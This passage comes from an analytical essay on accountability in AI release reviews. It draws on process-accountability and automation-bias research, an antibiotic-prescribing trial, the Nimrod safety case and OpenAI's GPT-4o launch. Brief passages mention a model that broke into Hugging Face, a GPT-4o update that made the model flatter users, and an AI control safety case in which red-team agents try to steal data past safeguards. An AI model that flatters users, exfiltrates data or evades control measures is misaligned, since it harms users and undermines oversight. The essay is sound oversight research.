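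Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the simpler task but not in the harder one. Patil and colleagues say that outcome accountability improved performance in the harder task. But de Langhe and colleagues claim only that the advantage of process accountability didn't extend to it, and Sluga describes the two groups as about equally accurate there. Sluga also reports a more direct finding from later work by Patil and colleagues, that outcome accountability produces better results than process accountability when people must answer for following a specific standard that doesn't suit the task.

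Even the result for the simpler task is uncertain. Sluga repeated the experiment with students at the same university, after one of the original researchers had checked the materials. People who answered for their process again did better on average, but the difference was about half as large as before, and the data were consistent with no difference. Sluga found almost no other independent replications in research comparing process and outcome accountability, and thinks they are especially needed because researchers word their instructions so differently.

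Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from explaining judgments in either kind of task. In two experiments, with 144 and 110 participants, people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Some participants also had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them, and they couldn't tell in advance which 20. Explaining didn't change people's accuracy, and those who gave better reasons didn't make better judgments. The only effect was a small drop in confidence right after explaining a judgment.

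These experiments compared people who had to justify their process with people who didn't, whereas de Langhe and colleagues compared people who had to justify their process with people who answered for outcomes. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore suspect that outcome accountability made people worse in the earlier studies, and that process accountability did little to make them better. This is hard to confirm from their data, because all their participants earned money for accurate answers and so had some outcome accountability too.

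Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) also report a null result in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*. An earlier experiment had suggested that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Rollwage and colleagues tested which kind of accountability was responsible, but found no effect of either kind in two experiments.

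### Checking the 2022 meta-analysis

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of nine experiments with a stated total of 1,080 participants. It found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. Performance was better under outcome accountability by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, and better under process accountability by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

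This would support the explanation from the tournament, but the list of experiments contains errors. It gives 207 participants answering for outcomes and 215 for process in both the forecasting tournament and the second part of an unrelated computer simulation by Davis and colleagues (2007). In the tournament paper, 215 of the people who forecast alone answered for outcomes and 207 for process. The numbers therefore belong to the tournament, in the opposite order, and somebody probably copied them into the simulation's row by mistake.

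The listed participants also add up to 1,362, not 1,080. If the second part of the simulation had the same 90 participants as the first, the total would be 1,030, which doesn't match either. It isn't clear whether the wrong numbers went into the calculations. If they did, they could have distorted the result for complex tasks considerably, since those two rows account for about three-quarters of its listed participants.

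The figure for simple tasks is also questionable, because one of the three experiments behind it is listed with 80 participants answering for outcomes and none for process, which would leave nothing to compare.

The division into simple and complex tasks is also debatable. The raters gave the same complexity score to predicting the popularity of phones and forecasting world politics, although de Langhe and colleagues had used one version of the phone task as an example of a relatively simple judgment. Results also varied widely within each category. And since the tournament is one of the six experiments with complex tasks, Sharon and colleagues can't provide independent support for its results. The direction of their findings is plausible, but the size of the effects is unreliable.

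### Which kind of task is a safety review?

As in the tournament, nobody has a complete set of rules for doing a safety review well, and rules that worked for one model may fail for the next. A reviewer using last year's checklist could easily underestimate a new model, as OpenAI did with the one that broke into Hugging Face. If she answers only for completing the checklist, she has little reason to ask whether it still covers the right dangers.

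However, tournament forecasters had more than 130 questions with clear answers, and they found out within months whether they had been right, which helped them improve. Chang and colleagues say it's an open question whether their results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. A deployment reviewer faces similar uncertainty with much less feedback. She may judge only a few models a year, and serious harm is rare enough that a careless reviewer could have a spotless record for a long time.

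Some parts of a reviewer's work are more routine. For example, there is a known right way to check that testers used the version of the model that the company plans to release, and she can reasonably answer for having followed it. But she has no settled procedure for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and few results to learn from. For that judgment, the loose kind of process accountability that psychologists used in the laboratory seems a better fit than a checklist. She would have to defend her reasoning to people whose preferred method she doesn't know, and she could change her own method when a new model required it.

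## Pilots watching automation and doctors prescribing antibiotics

The tournament forecasters worked out their own probabilities, and nobody acted on their forecasts. A deployment reviewer mostly reads results from automated tests, and her recommendation affects a product people will use. Researchers have studied these two conditions separately. Psychologists have tested, often in flight simulators, whether accountability makes people check automated aids more carefully. In a medical trial, doctors had to justify certain antibiotic prescriptions before issuing them.

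### Errors that come with an automated aid

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid when other available evidence contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on her group's experiments, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow the aid without checking it or despite evidence that it's wrong. Someone reviewing an AI model would make an omission error if she overlooked a dangerous ability because no automated test had flagged it. She would make a commission error if she accepted an AI grader's verdict of "safe" when the transcripts in her file showed otherwise.

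In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their other instruments never were.

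The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these wrong instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

The students made these mistakes even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Similarly, automated tests probably help AI companies catch more problems overall, but reviewers who have the tests may stop looking for the problems they miss.

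### Students who answered for accuracy, and pilots who answered anyway

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether students in a flight simulation would make fewer omission and commission errors if they had to justify their performance. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than students who didn't have to justify anything. Students who had to justify their response times or how well they tracked the moving target did not make fewer errors.

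This is probably because people watch what they expect to be asked about. A student accountable for tracking has no extra reason to look at the gauges. Similarly, a safety reviewer accountable for finishing on schedule has little reason to open the transcripts behind a test score, even if she learns well in advance what she is accountable for.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found something similar with 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. The students' automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were accountable.

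The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues (1998) had experienced pilots fly simulated flights using airline-type automation in cockpits with computer displays. Making some of the pilots answer for their performance did not significantly change it. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

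This second result is weaker evidence that accountability works, because nobody randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more. If so, a company couldn't get pilots to check more by demanding explanations. The researchers also looked for the pattern after their main comparison had failed, and anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look meaningful by chance.

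Accountability may still affect pilots, despite the main result. Professional pilots are used to answering for what they do in a cockpit, so the experimenters may have added little to the accountability that all the pilots already felt. That would fit Schillemans's observation that accountability affects students more than professionals. If so, AI companies might also gain little from making their reviewers fill in another form, since those reviewers presumably take their work seriously already.

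When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also often remembered seeing signals that they would have expected but that hadn't been there. They needn't have been lying or defending themselves, but an investigator who relied on their accounts would have concluded that they had checked more than they had. A reviewer who explains her approval a month later could similarly misremember which test results she read, so notes made while she was reading them would be more reliable.

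Adding a second person doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) reports that two-person crews in another flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the aid's output did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. A second signature on a safety form may therefore add little if both people read the same automated summary.

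There is little research on accountability in work with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies, the 2000 flight experiment and the one by Shah and Bliss, but missed the study of pilots. Wilkins then ran a computer game in which 40 people shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not on the other eight measures. People who think nobody is recording anything also have little reason to try, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of accountability.

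### Reviewing what an AI suggests

Kupfer and colleagues studied the same question in hiring instead of cockpits. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard whose recommendations were sometimes wrong. One group received general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked the dashboard more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. Those warned about errors checked more, but those told they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers.

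People can be told they are responsible without being held accountable. Wilkins describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. The participants in the hiring study knew that the decision was theirs, but this is weaker than expecting to be questioned about it. Many sign-off forms have the same weakness. Someone who signs "I take responsibility for this approval" accepts the blame, but she hasn't been told that anyone will ask how she reached her view.

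European law also relies partly on awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that suppliers of high-risk AI systems, which include some hiring tools, must enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls on the supplier, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and decides how the overseers work. The hiring experiment gives the law some support, since a warning about errors made people check more.

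*Bias in the Loop*, by survey researchers Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reports the largest recent experiment on reviewing AI output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped produce. The experiment tested the effect of extra work, which people often confuse with accountability, but it didn't test accountability itself.

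2,784 online workers each looked at ten tables from company reports. For each table, they saw a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the rest also had to find the right figure and type it in.

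Workers who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions, whether those were wrong or correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to object but no better at telling correct figures from wrong ones. Tetlock and Mellers described the same shift in threshold in their intelligence analysts, though here it favoured approval.

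A safety process can easily create this imbalance by accident. If a reviewer can approve a model by ticking a box but has to write three pages to block it, she has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the model. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. A company could likewise let reviewers raise a concern in a sentence and ask someone else to work out the remedy.

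Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus was small, and many of the errors were hard to find. Workers caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who lacks the expertise to spot a flaw in a safety test probably won't spot it just because a board will question her.

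Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 295 people who judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, using guidance that was right only half of the time. Among people who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Among people who thought it came from humans, trust in humans made no difference. Neither study assigned attitudes at random, so, as with the pilots' feelings of accountability, the attitudes may not have caused the differences. Still, Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems.

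Results from online workers may also not apply to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Where other studies of this kind did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey compares experiments with different tasks, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

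### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

A reviewer could also protect her judgment by recording it before she sees what the AI recommends. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered an experiment that uses this order. Participants forecast demand for a product, see an AI's forecast and then give their final forecast. Some learn that they will be responsible for the AI's errors, and others learn that a separate analytics team will be responsible. A second experiment will separate the effect of who bears the blame from the effects of monitoring performance and letting users challenge the AI.

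The order allows the researchers to calculate how far the advice moved each person, a measure called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its forecast. The experiment is due to run until December 2027. It should show whether blame for the AI's errors makes people rely on it less, but not whether forecasting first helps, because everyone who receives the AI's advice will have forecast first.

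The defensive bolstering in the 1989 experiment is one reason to be cautious about this order. If a board can see a reviewer's first verdict, she may cling to it when the AI has found something she missed. She could avoid this by keeping it private until she makes her recommendation, although nobody in the experiment had that option.

### A justification before the prescription

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics can't cure. Most earlier attempts to stop this relied on the assumption that doctors didn't know the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the published plan for a trial in American primary care, starts from the possibility that doctors knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics anyway.

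Meeker and colleagues (2016) reported the results in the medical journal *JAMA*. The trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices and lasted 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of these measures:

- **Accountable justification:** clinicians had to give a reason before prescribing an antibiotic that the guidelines advised against.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the computer system offered other treatments when a clinician tried to prescribe an antibiotic.
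- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received a monthly email about whether they were among the "top performers", the tenth of clinicians with the fewest inappropriate prescriptions in their region.

The review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the justification prompt worked in an earlier pilot. When a clinician began to order an antibiotic, an alert summarised the guidelines for the patient's diagnosis and asked for a reason in free text. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record stated that no justification was given. If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything and nothing appeared in the record.

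The medical news site MDedge and Balbi, in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, give these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Measure | At the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22% | 6% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more in practices with the justification prompt than in those with no intervention. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of similar research, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points for this difference. Peer comparison reduced prescribing by 5.2 points relative to no intervention, and the effect of suggested alternatives wasn't statistically significant.

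More than half of the fall in the justification group would probably have happened without the prompt, since prescribing also fell by 11 points among clinicians who received none of the measures. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) attributes that second fall to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. If so, being observed was itself a mild form of accountability. The short course on the guidelines that all the clinicians had taken may also have helped.

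In the pilot, this background fall could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the prompts. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell et al., 2016) reported that inappropriate prescribing dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year among clinicians who received the prompts, and by about as much among those who didn't. The pilot was much smaller than the main trial, and its results were compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm, so it doesn't contradict the later finding. An AI company that saw fewer incidents after introducing written justifications would also struggle to know why, and unlike the researchers, it would have no comparison group.

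### Thinking harder, or avoiding the form?

Unlike in the laboratory studies, qualified professionals in the trial made decisions about real patients over many months, and they had to give their reasons before the prescription went through. At first, some may have made up their minds before they saw the prompt, since it appeared only when they began to order the drug. But after seeing it a few times, they would have expected it and could take it into account while they were still talking to the patient. Backing down was also easy because a clinician could cancel the order without leaving any trace of having changed her mind, whereas the students in the 1989 experiment had already given ratings that their partner would see.

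But it's not clear that the prompt made anyone think more self-critically. Only clinicians who went ahead with the antibiotic had to type, so some may have cancelled the order to avoid typing, like the online workers who accepted the AI's figure because rejecting it meant more work. Others may have wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues, and the guidelines on the screen told them what those colleagues were likely to think. On Tetlock's model, conformity could explain the result without any preemptive self-criticism.

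For antibiotics, this hardly matters. The trial counted only diagnoses for which the guidelines advise against the drugs, and it left out patients with chronic conditions that might justify them. Almost any reason for prescribing less was therefore a good one, whether the clinician had reflected deeply or just disliked typing. A reviewer deciding whether to release an AI model usually has no such guideline, so if a prompt made her block more models, that alone wouldn't show that her judgment had improved. (She could also ask an AI model to write the reasons for her, which would remove the effort along with any thought that came with it.)

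The prompt is a better match for the routine parts of a safety review. Suppose a company requires that outside testers get at least two weeks with a model before its release. Everyone involved knows the rule, as the clinicians knew the guidelines, but they may be tempted to break it just this once. If a manager had to write down her reason for cutting the testing short, and her colleagues could read it, she might decide to wait.

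### After the prompts ended

Inappropriate prescribing rose again in the year after the trial. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, clinicians who had received the peer comparison emails still had a significantly lower rate of inappropriate prescribing than the control group at the end of that year, but those who had received the justification prompts did not.

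This resembles the "elastic-band shifts" that Tetlock saw once an audience had gone. The clinicians had learned to answer the prompt, but many stopped asking themselves its question when it no longer appeared. The effect of peer comparison may have lasted longer because clinicians learned something about themselves from it that they could remember, although the trial didn't test why.

AI companies would find peer comparison hard to copy because the emails relied on data from thousands of visits and a clear definition of an inappropriate prescription, and release reviews have no equivalent of either. A company that relies on written justifications instead will probably have to ask for them at every release, including when the schedule is tight and the last few models have caused no trouble.

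## The Nimrod safety case: an argument written for a conclusion already held

Clinicians who saw the antibiotic prompt could still cancel the prescription. In the early 2000s, by contrast, British engineers had to show in writing that the Nimrod, a military aircraft that had already been flying for more than 30 years, was safe, and they concluded that it was. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

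The engineers wrote a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that regulators couldn't write rules fast enough to keep up with new technology, so they made the people running a dangerous operation find its risks and show how they controlled them. AI developers now face a similar problem, and some have adopted safety cases too.

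The British government published an independent inquiry into the accident, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, wrote the report.

### Who wrote, checked and signed it

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in October 1969. A pipe carrying air at about 400°C ran through a bay in the lower fuselage, close to a fuel tank. In about 1989 the manufacturer fitted permanent mid-air refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, got into the bay and ignited on the hot pipe. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher.

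The safety case should have identified this. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each of the three organisations involved did.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further work. Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot pipe, was open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

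QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. It later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. The team then carried out the third phase, deciding how serious the outstanding hazards were, and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

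In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He also called the safety case "entirely outsourced", which is harsher on BAE than his review was. The ministry's staff had H73 available to them after the contractor finished, and they could have asked for a proper assessment.

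### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way to document something they already knew. The Military Aviation Authority, which Defence Equipment & Support describes as one of the most significant results of the review, lists errors that a look at the aircraft or its records could have corrected:

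| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply an air-conditioning system |
| Insulation reduced the surface temperature of the hot-air pipes | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
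| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

As the Military Aviation Authority points out, the imaginary fire suppression system may also have discouraged people from thinking harder about fire. The safety case also missed the danger from a valve just in front of the bay. Fuel had escaped from this valve during earlier mid-air refuelling and could run back along the fuselage and enter through its joints.

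The people most likely to notice these mistakes worked at RAF Kinloss, the Scottish base where the Nimrods were stationed. None of them helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Anyone who wanted full access to it had to use a single computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

The assumption had some basis, because thirty years of flying is evidence of safety. But that record is weak evidence about rare accidents, and weaker still when the aircraft and its use have changed. The Nimrods had gained new equipment, their parts were ageing, and from the late 1990s the air force flew them more heavily. In November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

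### How the decision came first

The decision to fly the Nimrod was already decades old when the safety case was written. A finding that it was unsafe would have come at a very bad time, because the air force needed the aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan and their replacements were late. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, calls the usual result of writing the argument this late an "apologetic safety case". If engineers find a serious problem after the design is final, they have to redesign the system, restrict its use, or, most cheaply by far, put together the best argument they can from the evidence they have.

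In principle, the ministry could have refused full approval without grounding the fleet. It could have approved the Nimrod for most flights but stopped mid-air refuelling until somebody had assessed the fire risk. To do that, its staff would have had to treat approval as an open question.

BAE also knew which answer its customer wanted, because the customer already owned the aircraft and was flying them. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general tended to give "the answer which the customer or designer wants".

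The people who should have caught BAE's mistakes relied on BAE's account of its own work. Nobody at QinetiQ had read BAE's safety case, so QinetiQ's signature wasn't the second opinion it appeared to be. The two-person crews in the flight simulator had a similar weakness. Haddon-Cave also quotes a railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

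This partly resembles the defensive bolstering in the 1989 experiment. However, those students expected a partner who might disagree with them, and they worked at their defence. The people who approved the Nimrod safety case had little reason to expect hard questions, and several did hardly any work. The problem in the Nimrod case was therefore too little accountability as much as late accountability. A company that makes its staff write the same kind of document earlier could easily get the same result if nobody reads it critically.

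### What one accident can prove

Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had killed the crew before he opened the safety case. H73 stands out now, but at the time it was one of many open hazards, and someone reading the safety case before the crash might have worried about a different one. One disaster also can't show how often safety cases fail, because nobody holds a public inquiry into the safety case of an aircraft that hasn't crashed. Other safety cases may have been just as careless without anyone finding out, and some may have prevented accidents that nobody will hear about.

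The physical cause isn't completely certain. Enemy forces in the area cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE said in response to the review that the cause "will never finally be determined". But investigators had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment, and two specialist agencies, one British and one American, confirmed their main conclusions.

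A larger difficulty is that the Nimrod example can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of overwork, weak supervision and outsourcing. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, whose logistics branch had to cut its costs by 20%. In 1998 a team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet warned of too few staff, declining experience and "perceived overstretch". Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The leader of the Nimrod team later said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of management above him. People so distracted might have done a poor job even on a brand-new aircraft.

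The Nimrod case shows that three experienced organisations can approve a safety case while a large share of its hazards remain open, and that an "independent" signature can mean almost nothing. It also suggests that a late justification can still be useful. Haddon-Cave believed that a carefully prepared safety case would have led the ministry to identify the fire risk and prevent the accident, even though it would have been written 30 years after the first design flaw.

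### The criticism from Leveson and the practitioners' reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks careless staff are only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. As Hawkins summarises her criticism, such an argument invites confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached and tend to ignore evidence against it. The risk is greater when they start the argument only after the system is complete, because they are then under pressure to show that it is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias may be impossible.

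Some people who work with safety cases disagree. White (2014), who had written several, responded in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. White accepted that an author sets out to argue that a system is safe, but replied that "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". This isn't much protection, because authors choose which evidence to look at, and a reader who doesn't go back to the records can't tell what they left out. The Nimrod safety case cited "in-service data" for its claim that fuel leaks were improbable, but the actual service record contradicted it.

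Another contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* had seen companies present the same case for the same equipment to regulators who required safety cases and to civil aviation authorities, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors worked under a safety-case regime. This is a fair defence of safety cases relative to other kinds of certification, but comparing them wouldn't reveal any bias they might share.

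Defenders of safety cases also have a good reason to prefer an explicit argument. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that when a developer only has to satisfy a standard, the safety argument stays implicit and a gap in it can go unnoticed. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to keep them but write them in-house with help from maintainers and operators, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody began by assuming safety.

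Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, deny that developers write them only at the end of a project, but find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost.

Hawkins suggests building disagreement into the writing of the argument. The person writing it proposes one step, then looks for challenges to that step before going on to the next. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the writer starts with the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", treats this as an open question, and divides it into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each of these claims must withstand its own challenges. An independent reviewer then examines the finished argument, and the writer revises it when the pump or its use changes.

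A challenge can rebut a claim with evidence that it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence offered doesn't support it. Both kinds would have helped with the Nimrod. A maintenance log that records a leak every fortnight rebuts the claim that couplings leak once in a million flying hours. A photograph of damaged insulation undercuts the argument that insulation keeps the pipes cooler, even if it doesn't prove that a fire will start.

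Kelly warned that organisations often have people who can assemble a safety case but lack people who can criticise one. The same person can't easily do both, so a company has to assign somebody else to argue against the case. It also has to record each doubt, the answer to it and who accepted that answer.

However, the Nimrod team did keep a record of doubts. It listed hazard H73 as unresolved, but the sign-off went ahead because it did not depend on closing that entry. When the ministry's staff later closed it, they just chose a reassuring label. A log of doubts helps only if an open entry can hold up approval and someone other than the author has to agree that the answer is good enough.

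### Safety cases for AI models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains the best-developed proposal for recording doubts about AI models. Its main example is an "inability argument", an argument that a model isn't capable enough to give much help with cyberattacks. Developers first build the positive case, then search systematically for "defeaters", meaning any information that casts doubt on part of the argument.

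Developers who expect a model to be harmless may test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out its dangerous abilities, then treat its failures as evidence that it's safe. One defeater in the paper's example is "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". An entry like this is useful because a company could check it, for instance by asking outside security experts to choose a second set of tasks without seeing the first results, then comparing the two.

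The paper openly describes the developers' role as potentially "motivated reasoning towards a maximally strong argument for system safety". This is reasonable if somebody equally capable argues the other side, as in a courtroom, but without an opponent the developers' argument presents only one side of the case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped develop another approach, which uses simulated attacks as its main evidence. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to steal data in a copy of its working environment, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The argument holds only if the red team has tried hard enough, so a half-hearted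 attack is a flaw in the safety case. But the red team may have no reason to try hard if it reports to the manager who wants to deploy the agent.

The institute's researchers have also drafted safety cases for methods that don't fully work yet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) describes how training models to debate each other might one day support a claim that a model is honest, and lists the research problems that someone would have to solve first. No launch depends on the argument, so its writers have little reason to hide the gaps. They would be under more pressure to hide them if a company had a finished model waiting.

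*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed from safety assurance, and recommends methods that engineers already use in safety-critical work. Those methods are worth considering, although the Nimrod safety case also came from an experienced industry.

There is little evidence yet that any of these proposals leads to better decisions about AI models. A company that adopts one can at least avoid the conditions in which the Nimrod safety case was written, first by starting the work earlier. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's staff write their report on safeguards after a model has crossed a danger threshold, when the company has already paid to train it. They could instead draft the argument before training and write down which test results would invalidate it. A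 bad result would then be harder to explain away, because they would have set the criteria before knowing whether the model would meet them.

The critics need access to the model, the raw test results and the staff who use the model every day, because a critic who sees only the finished argument is in QinetiQ's position. They also need enough time to follow up what they find. Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, which are a related kind of written argument, need the same access and time.

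Refusing to sign off should be easier for an AI company than it was for the air force, since a company can hold back an unreleased model without taking anything out of service. That advantage shrinks once staff rely on the model for their own work or customers have heard a launch date. It also helps if reviewers have options between full release and cancellation. When one serious doubt is still open, they can then approve the model without internet access or only for a small group of customers.

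## OpenAI's GPT-4o: testers, launch dates and who decided

The Nimrod was already in service when engineers had to argue that it was safe. OpenAI had more freedom in two disputed decisions about GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, because both times it could have kept using its existing model. In May 2024, it launched GPT-4o after a week of tests for catastrophic risks. In April 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users, and began withdrawing the update within days. Much of what happened is public, but nobody measured what the participants were thinking, so any account of their motives is an interpretation.

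### A week of testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted in a trial version the year before. That version also created the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI said would help the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. In a safety update, OpenAI pledged not to release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until it had brought the score back down.

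According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The report relied on three people who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. One of the three complained that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

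A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. Neither is quoted as denying that the party invitation came first.

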